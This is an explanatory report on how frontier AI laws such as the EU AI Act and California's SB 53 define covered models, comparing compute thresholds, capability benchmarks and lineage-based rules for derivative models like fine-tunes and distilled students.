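# Defining Covered AI Models for Regulation: Properties or Ancestry

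## What does it mean to define a regulated model by its properties or by its ancestry?

Frontier AI laws place special duties on companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and do much else without having been built for any one task. The best known is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. California followed in 2025 with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), and New York with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act. The EU act requires developers of top-tier models to test them adversarially, assess and reduce large-scale risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. Developers of other general-purpose models mainly have to document them, adopt a copyright policy and summarize their training data.

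A *covered model* is a model to which a given law's duties apply. Legislators can define covered models with a *property-based criterion*, which tests a feature of the model, such as the amount of computation used to train it or its score on a test of dangerous abilities. Or they can use a *lineage-based criterion*, which is based on the earlier models it was derived from, so that descendants of a covered model are covered too.

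### Why the line matters

Nobody can comply with a frontier AI law or enforce it unless it defines which models it covers. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) point out in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* that the phrase "frontier model" has no self-evident meaning. If the definition were vague, they write, some companies would overcomply out of caution, while others would undercomply by accident and be punished for it. The public would face weaker compliance, more expensive enforcement, less protection and more litigation over which companies the law covers.

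A precise definition can still cover the wrong models. One that is too narrow lets a dangerous model reach the public without the tests legislators wanted, while one that is too wide makes small firms and university groups pay for risk assessments of models that pose no unusual danger. American export controls on supercomputers made both errors in turn. In the 1990s the rules defined a supercomputer by the number of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Commercial machines soon passed that threshold, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly to avoid hurting the domestic computer industry. Later the measure became obsolete, and according to Bullock and colleagues, the controls were then ineffective at best for several years.

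Drafters also differ over whether it is worse to cover too few models or too many. The May 2024 version of SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor later vetoed, covered models above a compute threshold and any model expected to perform as well as those. The performance test was there to avoid missing capable models that were trained cheaply. The final version dropped that test and added a minimum training cost of $100 million, so that the bill wouldn't cover cheap models as computing prices fell. In *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook of legal definitions edited by Cavello, Garcia and colleagues (2026), Stan Adams treats this as a dilemma for every regulator, who must either settle for a rule that covers most of the foreseeable risks or spend far more to cover the unusual cases. For AI models, many of those unusual cases are models made from other models.

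### How developers make models out of other models

A modern AI model is in practice a very large file of numbers called *weights*. They set how strongly each node in a neural network acts on the next, and training adjusts them to improve the network's outputs. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) propose that regulators define a model as its trained parameters (the weights and similar learned numbers) plus its architecture, the specification of how to compute with them. Under this definition, a chatbot's standing instructions and any database it consults belong to the surrounding *system*, so a company that rewrites only the instructions has not changed the model.

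*Pre-training* is the first and most expensive stage of training. The developer runs the network over billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The usual unit for this work is the *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication.

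*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on additional data, to adapt it to a task or change its behaviour. It usually takes a tiny fraction of the original computation. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) adds that a person can do it without knowing how the original was built. Some methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on, called an adapter. Sun and colleagues count the adapter as part of the model because it consists of trained parameters and does nothing by itself.

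*Quantisation* stores a model's weights at lower precision, for instance in 4 bits each instead of 16, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. It rounds the weights and need not involve training. *Merging* combines the weights of several models into one, in the simplest case by averaging the weights at each position, and takes almost no computation.

In *distillation*, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can have a different architecture and need not copy any of the teacher's weights. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger model, and the method works even when the teacher's weights are secret.

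A *derivative* is a model made from an earlier one, called the *base model*. Everyone counts quantised copies, fine-tunes and merges as derivatives. People disagree about whether a distilled student model is one, because distillation transfers the teacher's behaviour, not its weights.

All of this is easiest with an *open-weight model*, one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. "Open source" is a stricter term, and most open-weight developers keep their training data and code private. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases one-directional because a company can release a closed model's weights later but can't withdraw them once they are public. After release, the developer can't see who is running the model or how they have modified it.

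### Two kinds of criterion

A property-based rule can be written as a condition on one model at a time. Pick a feature *f* and a threshold *t*, and the model *m* is covered if *f*(*m*) ≥ *t*. The feature might be training compute, the number of parameters, the size of the dataset or a benchmark score. The threshold need not be a fixed number. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts general-purpose models and systems as frontier AI if their scores across a wide range of capability benchmarks trail the best by a year at most, so a model can leave the category merely because its rivals improve. (Legislators also use facts about the developer, such as revenue. Those decide which companies owe duties and say little about the model.)

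Under a lineage-based rule, a model is covered if at least one of the models it was derived from is covered.

- The rule cannot start by itself. Some first model has to be covered on another ground, whether a property or a regulator's list, before there is anything to inherit.
- The rule repeats. If a fine-tune of a covered model is covered, so is a fine-tune of the fine-tune, and so on down every branch.
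- The rule therefore needs a stopping point, unless legislators are content to regulate every hobbyist's variant of a popular model.

SB 1047 in its final form used both properties and ancestry to define covered models. It first covered models that met its compute and cost tests. It also covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model, but only if the fine-tuning used at least 3×10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Inherited coverage therefore depended on a property test as well as ancestry.

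The case for defining a regulated model by its properties is that they are more closely tied to the danger. Two equally capable models can do equal harm, and it is hard to see why one should escape regulation because its developer started from scratch. The case for ancestry is that anyone who copies a model's weights also gets its capabilities, at almost no cost. A fine-tune of a very powerful model looks trivial if it is judged only by the computation used to fine-tune it.

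Derivatives can also inherit defects. Tse and colleagues warn that when a large share of applications are built on a few open base models, an unresolved flaw in one of those models can cause failures in many places at once. But ancestry is only a rough guide to how a derivative will behave. Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards. A derivative may therefore be more dangerous than its base model, so a favorable assessment of the base model doesn't establish that the derivative is safe. A derivative trained for a narrow task may instead be much less useful for causing harm.

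### Coverage, novelty and responsibility

People arguing about derivative models often conflate three questions: whether a model is covered, whether it is a new model or another form of an old one, and who owes the duties. A rule can settle any one of these without settling the others.

If a cloud company hosts an unmodified copy of a covered open-weight model, the model is not new, but that doesn't settle whether the host has any duties or whether they all stay with the original developer. When a firm retrains a covered model so heavily that everyone agrees the result is new, whether the new model is covered still depends on the test. A lineage test would cover it regardless of its capabilities, but a capability test might not. Even once coverage is settled, a legislator could put the duties on the *downstream modifier* (someone other than the original developer who changes a model), on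 the original developer, or on both for different parts of the work.

Sun and colleagues say that blurred boundaries lead to misallocated obligations, duplicated compliance work and gaps in enforcement. They attribute part of the problem in the EU to several proposals for deciding when a modification is large enough to create a new model without first defining what a model is. Their own definition addresses that gap, but they acknowledge that it does not settle how much change makes a model new.

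Responsibility can also shift when nobody has changed the model's weights. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app built on another company's language model, of producing obscene material for profit. The defendants argued that the ability to write such material was inherent in the model they had integrated. The court looked instead at how they had modified the system prompts, configured the safety constraints and designed the interaction. Although this was a criminal case about content and involved no frontier law, it shows that a court can clearly assign responsibility for a system's output when there is no question of whether the model is new.

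### Where the contrast blurs

A regulation can define a covered model by what it is (its properties) or by where it came from (its ancestry). Measured capability is a fairly good example of a property. A tester with the weights and enough hardware can run the model through a set of tasks and record the results without knowing anything about its past. The measurement may be poor, and it generally has to wait until training is over, but the evidence is in the model itself.

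Laws treat training compute as a property of a model, but it is a fact about the model's history. A common estimate of a language model's training compute is *C* ≈ 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (fragments of words) processed in training. Anyone with the model's weights can count *N*, but the weights contain no record of *D*. Suppose two models each have 100 billion parameters and are stored in files of the same size, but one processed 1 trillion tokens in training and the other processed 20 trillion. The first took about 6×10^23 FLOP to train and the second about 1.2×10^25, which puts the second above the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk.

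Bullock and colleagues describe training compute as easy to measure, monitor and verify, and say developers can estimate it before training starts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the regimes it reviews, including the EU's, rely on figures reported by developers, with no independent technical means of checking them. Both can be right, because a developer can easily calculate the figure from its logs, whereas an outsider with only the finished weights has to rely on what someone else reports. The outsider has much the same problem in finding out what a model descends from.

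Properties and ancestry are further mixed when a developer builds on earlier work. SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run together with that used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications, so calculating the total requires knowing the model's history. A capability test can also depend on a model's possible descendants as well as the model itself. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023 and revoked in January 2025, included in its regulated category models that "could be easily modified to exhibit" dangerous abilities.

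### Seven example models

Seven hypothetical models illustrate these differences. Model A has open weights, and its developer trained it from scratch with 2×10^26 FLOP. Five of the other six models draw on Model A in some way.

| Model | Origin | Compute spent in making it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Trained from scratch, weights public | 2×10^26 FLOP |
| 1. Quantised copy | A's weights, rounded to lower precision | No training |
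| 2. Small fine-tune | A, trained a little further on new data | 10^22 FLOP |
| 3. Further-trained model | A, trained much further by another firm | 8×10^25 FLOP |
| 4. Student | A separate model trained on A's outputs | 6×10^24 FLOP, costing $8 million |
| 5. Merge | The combined weights of two fine-tunes of A | Next to none |
| 6. Unrelated rival | Trained independently, matches A on benchmarks | 6×10^25 FLOP |

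The small fine-tune added one part in 20,000 to the computation used to train A. The further-trained model added 40 per cent, so its total is 2.8×10^26 FLOP if A's training counts and 8×10^25 if it doesn't. Training the student used 3 per cent as much compute as A, and the student contains none of A's weights. The table includes its price because some drafters use a cost test alongside the compute test. The merge has two parent models, and its maker may not know who produced either of them. The rival has no connection with A and reached the same scores with less than a third of the computation.

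## How well does training compute pick out the models a law is aimed at?

A threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the figure in American state laws, covers Model A but misses the unrelated rival, which matches A on benchmarks after 6×10^25 FLOP of training. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers both. Neither threshold covers the student, which used 6×10^24 FLOP, if only its own training counts. How much these misses matter depends on how accurately people can measure training compute and how closely it tracks what a model can do.

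### Estimating training compute

The formula *C* ≈ 6*ND*, for *N* parameters and *D* training tokens, comes from counting arithmetic operations. When a network processes one token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations, or 4 FLOP, for a total of about 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

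Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05×10^11) × (1.56×10^13) ≈ 3.8×10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, lists the same figure, which is nearly four times the EU's threshold and well under half the American threshold.

The other method estimates training compute from the hardware: *C* ≈ chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation. Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that a training run achieves. At 40 per cent utilisation, a hypothetical cluster of 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, would perform 8×10^18 FLOP per second. A training run on it would pass 10^25 FLOP after about two weeks and 10^26 FLOP after nearly five months.

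Outsiders often lack the inputs for either method. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers of the most capable systems increasingly withhold parameter counts and dataset sizes. In such cases Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to performance, using models with known compute. It then uses the curves to estimate another model's compute from its scores and takes the median across benchmarks. When Epoch AI tested this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the true figure was 7.9×10^24 FLOP but the estimate was 1.5×10^25, which wrongly placed the model above the EU's threshold of 10^25. A regulator can use such estimates to decide which developers to question, but near a threshold it needs the developer's own figures.

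### The case for a compute threshold

Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, argue that compute has several advantages for a legislator. It can be measured objectively as a single number, and training a large model always requires it. It also corresponds to performance, because models with more parameters and training data tend to be more capable, though particular abilities sometimes appear unexpectedly. Training a cutting-edge model costs millions of dollars, so a high threshold leaves out small companies, universities and individual researchers.

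A compute threshold can also apply before a model is finished. SB 53's definitions, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, cover a developer that has started training a frontier model and intends to use enough compute to pass the threshold. A capability test would generally have to wait for the finished model.

Pistillo and colleagues want a compute threshold to work as a filter that triggers further scrutiny, not as a measure of danger, and they want it to come with a mechanism for updating it. Most of the dispute over compute thresholds is about whether actual laws use them that way.

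### How 10^26 became the American figure

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations for reporting to the government, and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, in *Beyond FLOPs*, note that the administration meant both figures to be temporary. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, writes that no model on the market had yet crossed 10^26 and sees no strong technical basis for the number.

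President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but a California bill, SB 1047, had already used the same figure in February 2024. After the governor vetoed that bill, the state adopted the figure in SB 53, which has been law since January 2026. The statute counts "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer can't avoid the threshold by having its chips do the arithmetic in whole numbers.

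New York's RAISE Act originally combined the same compute threshold with a $100 million cost test and a clause on distilled models. An amendment in March 2026 removed both additions and adopted California's wording. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, takes effect on the same day. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the third such state law.

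Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Its definition of a frontier model largely follows the state laws, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The following month they introduced a narrower bill based on the draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which keeps the 10^26 threshold. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action since the bill went to committee on July 23. If the bill passed, its definition would matter far more than the state ones, because it contains a pre-emption clause aimed at all three state laws, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

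The EU chose a threshold ten times lower and gave it a different legal effect. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities warrant it. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn report that the Commission justified the figure by saying that nobody yet understood the capabilities of models above it well enough. The US Treasury uses the same figure in a rule that, since January 2025, has prohibited certain investments in Chinese AI systems trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The rule also requires notification of some investments in systems trained with more than 10^23 FLOP.

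| Law or bill | Compute line | Status in December 2026 | Who can revise the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Revoked January 2025 | No longer applies |
| EU AI Act | 10^25, rebuttable | In force | The Commission, by delegated act |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | In force | The legislature, after yearly official assessments |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | The legislature; official recommendations possible from 2028 |
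| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | The legislature; official recommendations possible from 2029 |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | House bill, in committee | The regulator, but only upwards |

The EU's figure was still 10^25 in September 2026, when *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed the thresholds in force. The Commission can change it by delegated act, a way of amending details without passing a new law, and the AI Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. California's Department of Technology has until January 1, 2027 to assess whether SB 53's definition still reflects technological developments.

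As developers spend more on training, more models cross a fixed compute threshold, which is a reason to raise it. But as algorithms improve, models need less compute to reach a given level of capability, which is a reason to lower it. The FRONTIER Act would require the regulator to consider algorithmic efficiency every two years, but would give it no power to lower the threshold. If more efficient algorithms made models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

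### How many models are above the lines

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and another 22 that it could not confidently place below that threshold. Only xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6×10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5×10^26, had estimates above 10^26. Epoch AI labels the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative, and the true figure could be as low as 5×10^25. Several other models on the list, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no numerical estimate.

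More recent counts are vaguer. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, written after the Illinois law passed, says that "only a handful" of models exceed 10^26. This is a law firm's description rather than a census, and the true number may well be higher because developers are disclosing less.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) contains the forecast that most commentators cite. It projects the size of the largest training run from spending, hardware prices and the length of runs. It then assumes that other models will be distributed below the largest one much as they have been since 2010, and counts how many would exceed each compute threshold. The median projection is about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If investment stalls, the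 projections for those dates are about 10 and 61; if it booms and spreads across more developers, they are about 80 and 528.

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has historically grown by a factor of 4.6 a year. At that rate, it grows tenfold in about 18 months, which is as large as the gap between the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and the American states' threshold of 10^26. The choice between the two therefore soon matters less than whether anyone updates the threshold.

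These counts treat each new large training run as one model. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, for example, count once, because DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3. A regulator that treated every modified version as a separate model would count far more than 200. The forecast also covers only "notable" models, meaning those that are highly cited, widely used, state of the art or otherwise important, so it will miss more and more models as the compute threshold falls further below what frontier models use.

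Maldonado objects that the American threshold was meant for a few systems and, if the forecast is right, will soon cover hundreds. Whether that is a failure depends on the law's purpose. If legislators are worried about a fixed level of danger, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, then 200 models with that ability all deserve attention, and a growing count means the problem is growing. If they want to watch the few most advanced models because nobody understands those yet, the threshold has to move as those models advance. The EU takes the second approach by defining "high-impact capabilities" relative to the most advanced models. The fixed number in American state law fits the first approach better, but only as long as a given amount of compute produces the same capability.

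### Better algorithms

In 2024 the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued that training compute does not pick out these models well. According to Ansari's summary, she claims that the relationship between compute and risk is not stable, that more compute need not mean more risk, and that thresholds ignore what happens once a model is in use. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds the same year as an initial filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. A paper by Pistillo and colleagues, including Heim, takes the same position.

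Hooker's point about stability has held up well. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn list several newer designs that need less training compute than the standard transformer. Google DeepMind's Griffin performed about as well as comparable transformers after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, and only those count towards *N* in the formula. Training a model with 600 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 5.4×10^25 FLOP if every parameter is active for every token. If only 40 billion are active at a time, it takes 3.6×10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold. The second model would probably be weaker than the first, but by much less than the 15-fold difference in compute.

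In Epoch AI's check of its own method, DeepSeek-v2's benchmark scores implied 4.6×10^24 FLOP of training compute, but the model took 1.0×10^24 to train. It performed like a typical model trained with more than four times as much compute.

Gains like this compound. If the compute needed for some dangerous capability halved every year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP in late 2023 would take 1.25×10^25 by late 2026, and a year later it would fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 too. The halving rate is only an assumption, but any steady improvement would eventually have the same result.

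The same check also offers some support for the defenders. Its models spanned a roughly fiftyfold range of compute, and across that range a model's compute could be estimated from its benchmark scores to within about a factor of two on average. Compute and performance are therefore still related closely enough to separate a frontier model from a small one, but not a model at 9×10^24 from one at 1.1×10^25. However, Epoch AI left out reasoning models, for which the relationship is most doubtful.

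### Compute spent after training

A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers. Developers can also use other methods, such as having a model attempt a problem many times and choosing the best attempt. These methods all use *inference compute*, the computation a model performs when someone uses it, and they can raise performance without adding to the model's training compute.

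Ansari finds that none of the thresholds he surveyed in the EU, the United States and the UK deals with inference. He suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that makes repeated attempts or reasons for longer. He gives no data for the hundredfold difference, so it is best read as an illustration. Epoch AI's decision not to infer the training compute of OpenAI's o1 from benchmark scores is firmer evidence of the problem. It declined because extra inference may change how training compute and benchmark scores are related.

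The state laws capture part of this because they count the compute used for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that developers use to teach models to reason at length. They don't count inference, the compute used when the model runs, and it would be hard to add. Two customers can run identical weights, one asking for a single quick answer and the other for a thousand attempts, so a model has no single inference figure. A legislator who wanted to include inference would have to decide how much to assume.

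A compute threshold can still be defended as a filter, since a filter can miss some models if there is another way to catch them. In the EU, the Commission can designate models below the threshold, and developers of models above it can argue that theirs should not be covered. The California and Illinois definitions allow neither. Crossing the threshold does bring scrutiny in those states, because many of the duties consist of assessing risks and publishing the results, but a dangerous model trained with 9×10^25 FLOP stays outside the definition until the legislature changes it. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, called 10^26 "an acceptable starting point" while warning that some powerful models might not be covered.

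Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn also worry that developers will stop training just short of the threshold and release models that are more error-prone than they need to be. They don't name a developer that has done this. It seems more likely with models that would have landed near the threshold anyway than with frontier models, where stopping at 10^26 would give competitors a large lead.

### Capability that comes from another model

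A developer can also avoid a large training run by starting from a model that has already had one. Maldonado's list of ways to do this includes distillation, quantisation, pruning (which removes parts of a network) and sparse upcycling (which turns an ordinary trained model into a mixture of experts). Each keeps much of the original model's behaviour while using a fraction of the compute needed to train it.

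Ansari reports that Pistillo and Villalobos list four techniques for getting frontier capabilities while staying under a training compute threshold. One is heavy use of inference compute. The other three are fine-tuning a smaller pre-trained model, reusing components of existing models, and expanding a model that someone has already trained. These three build on earlier models, so whether they keep a developer under the threshold depends on how much of the earlier training the law counts toward the total.

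## Can a law define covered models by what they can do?

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he questioned whether a law should pick out models by the cost and amount of computation. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) quotes the alternative in his veto message, which was to "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". Testing what a model can do is the most direct way to attempt that. A capability test would treat Model A and the unrelated rival alike, because they match on benchmarks. It would also cover the student if it were capable enough, however much of its ability came from A.

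### The EU's moving standard

The EU AI Act already defines its top tier by capability. A general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The 10^25 FLOP threshold only creates a presumption that a model has them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do not set a fixed level for these capabilities, and the Commission expects the required level to change as capabilities increase. A model could therefore stop meeting the definition once better models appeared, even though its weights had not changed and it was no safer.

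A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP is legally in the top tier as soon as it has high-impact capabilities. But its developer does not yet have to notify the Commission, even if the model scores highly on benchmarks, because only training compute triggers that duty. The Commission can change this by adding benchmarks through a delegated act.

A provider (the act's term for the company that puts a model on the market) must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Companies plan their computing in advance, so a provider can learn this before training starts. The notification can include arguments that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, supported by actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission also advises the provider to describe the model's architecture, size, training data and expected use of tools.

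The provider bears the burden of proof, and the Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold. Filing the arguments does not suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end at that point, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

A provider can't win this argument by pointing to safeguards it has added or plans to add. The Commission reasons that such a model still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing. Safeguards can help the provider meet its duties but don't exempt it from them. Otherwise, a provider could promise good safeguards and avoid the oversight meant to check whether they work. This matters particularly for open-weight models, because someone who downloads the weights may be able to remove the safeguards and keep the capabilities.

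The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. It has to conclude, using criteria in an annex to the act, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities. In its answers to common questions, the Commission adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. The Commission could use this power to designate a model like the student, at 6×10^24 FLOP.

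Duties under such a designation begin when the Commission informs the provider. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only by giving reasons that have arisen since the decision. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to give the required notice. In that case, the duties date back to when the model first met the condition, and the provider may be fined.

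The act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. But the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (August 2026) names no designated model, so it doesn't support unofficial claims that the Commission has designated one. The AI Office, which enforces these rules within the Commission, already treats some models as posing systemic risk. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, with extra questions for the providers of such models. Those models may be in the top tier under the compute presumption, which doesn't require a designation.

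### California's fixed standard

The performance test in the May 2024 draft of SB 1047 covered models trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect them to perform as well as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. The draft called for comparing them on benchmarks commonly used to measure the general performance of leading models.

The bill measured models against a fixed 2024 standard, whereas the EU's test compares them with the most advanced models. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every year, a model trained in 2029 with about 3×10^24 FLOP would match the 2024 standard. The bill would have covered it even if it were far behind the best models of that year.

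The standard was also hypothetical. Pistillo and Villalobos, using data from the end of 2024, found no known model above 10^26. A developer would have had to estimate how well such a model trained in 2024 would have scored and compare its own model with that estimate.

Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, dropped the clause because of concerns, reported in MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, that it would eventually cover smaller models with similar general capability, even ones that did worse on any given benchmark. The blogger thezvi wrote in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that replacing the clause with the $100 million cost test severely weakened the bill. The clause had extended coverage to models below the compute threshold, while the cost test exempted some models above it. If Model A dated from 2024, the May draft would have covered the unrelated rival, but the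 final compute test would not.

The early bill also had a "limited duty exemption", roughly similar to the EU's rebuttal, for models whose developers could rule out hazardous capabilities. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed amendments that eliminated it. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a commentary, objects that removing the exemption raised costs without improving safety. Legislators had already removed both capability tests by the time Newsom asked whether the law should look at actual risks.

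### Broad descriptions and named models

In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The framework reportedly defines those models by their state-of-the-art capabilities and the risk they pose to national security. Officials can apply such a definition to a model of any size or origin. But developers need to know how officials will measure those capabilities and risks, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework.

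Officials can also name the models they want to regulate. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the resulting arrangement as licensing in practice, although the executive order disclaims any licensing requirement.

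A law that names the models it covers leaves little doubt about which ones count, and officials don't need a formula that will still work in five years. But they have to keep adding names as new models come out. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) listed seven frontier models in mid-May, at least three of which were released in the second half of April.

Naming also works better for closed models than for open ones. Anthropic keeps its weights private, so it controls which versions exist. If the Commerce Department named an open model such as Model A, anyone could offer a fine-tuned copy under another name, and the order would cover that copy only if it had a rule about derivatives.

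Sexton wants the federal government to designate models by capability, in coordination with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models. Maldonado wants Congress to have CAISI write and regularly update a definition based on the capabilities most relevant to catastrophic harm. Neither proposes a specific test.

### What a written test looks like

In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), writing as outside experts for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, propose a way to measure these capabilities. A tester would run each model on a set of public benchmarks and combine the results into a single score. The benchmark weights would come from principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of results on which models differ most.

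They tried this on 33 models with four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge), GPQA-diamond (hard science questions), MATH-level-5 (mathematics) and HumanEval (programming). The resulting formula multiplies each result, expressed as a fraction between 0 and 1, by a weight: 3.27 for GPQA-diamond, 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 2.30 for MATH-level-5 and 1.98 for HumanEval. It then adds the weighted results and subtracts 5.25 to get the combined score.

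A regulator would choose a reference model, and any model that scored at least as well would have high-impact capabilities. For illustration, Hobbhahn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some of their results were:

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | Combined score | Reaches GPT-4o's score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79.2% | 66.2% | 3.11 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.3% | 55.1% | 1.83 | Yes |
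| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.4% | 44.9% | 1.11 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 43.9% | 0.99 | Reference |
| Mistral Large | 69.7% | 41.9% | 0.94 | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2% | 35.9% | 0.52 | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9% | 7.1% | −2.66 | No |

The test covers some models that the EU's compute threshold excludes, and excludes some that the threshold covers. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8×10^25 FLOP to train, well above the threshold, but scored below GPT-4o. Qwen2.5-72B took 7.9×10^24 FLOP, below the threshold, but scored above GPT-4o. If legislators care about capability, the test corrects the threshold's classification of both models.

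The ranking is fairly stable. When Hobbhahn and colleagues removed any one benchmark, the new order had a rank correlation of between 0.91 and 0.93 with the original, where 1 means an identical order. But a small change in one benchmark score can move a model across the boundary. Mistral Large would have passed GPT-4o's score if it had scored about 1.6 percentage points higher on GPQA-diamond alone.

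The choice of reference model matters much more. Nine of the 33 models scored at least as well as GPT-4o, but only two would have qualified with o1-preview as the reference. No statistical method can determine the right reference, and Hobbhahn and colleagues leave the choice to the regulator. They suggest that by July 2025 OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been a more realistic reference than GPT-4o.

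A single score also gives little information about particular dangers. The main component, which measures general ability, explained 69 per cent of the variation in results. Hobbhahn and colleagues note that coding benchmarks would be useless for assessing biological capabilities. The Joint Research Centre's *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* therefore proposes combining capability triggers with safety benchmarks for specific risks, though many of those benchmarks are still in development.

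### The same model can pass or fail

A capability test can badly underestimate a model. DeepSeek-R1 came third from last of the 33 models, even though its base model, V3, came fifth. R1 kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer, and the test counted this as a lack of ability.

Hobbhahn and colleagues flag the result as broken and call the exercise a proof of concept that a real regulator would have to do much more rigorously. Still, their proposal would screen out any model scoring below 65 per cent on MMLU-Pro before running the other benchmarks, so R1 would have been screened out with its 49.9 per cent. A tester would probably notice such an odd score for a famous model but might miss it for an obscure one. A lineage test would have covered R1 because it descends from V3, which was covered.

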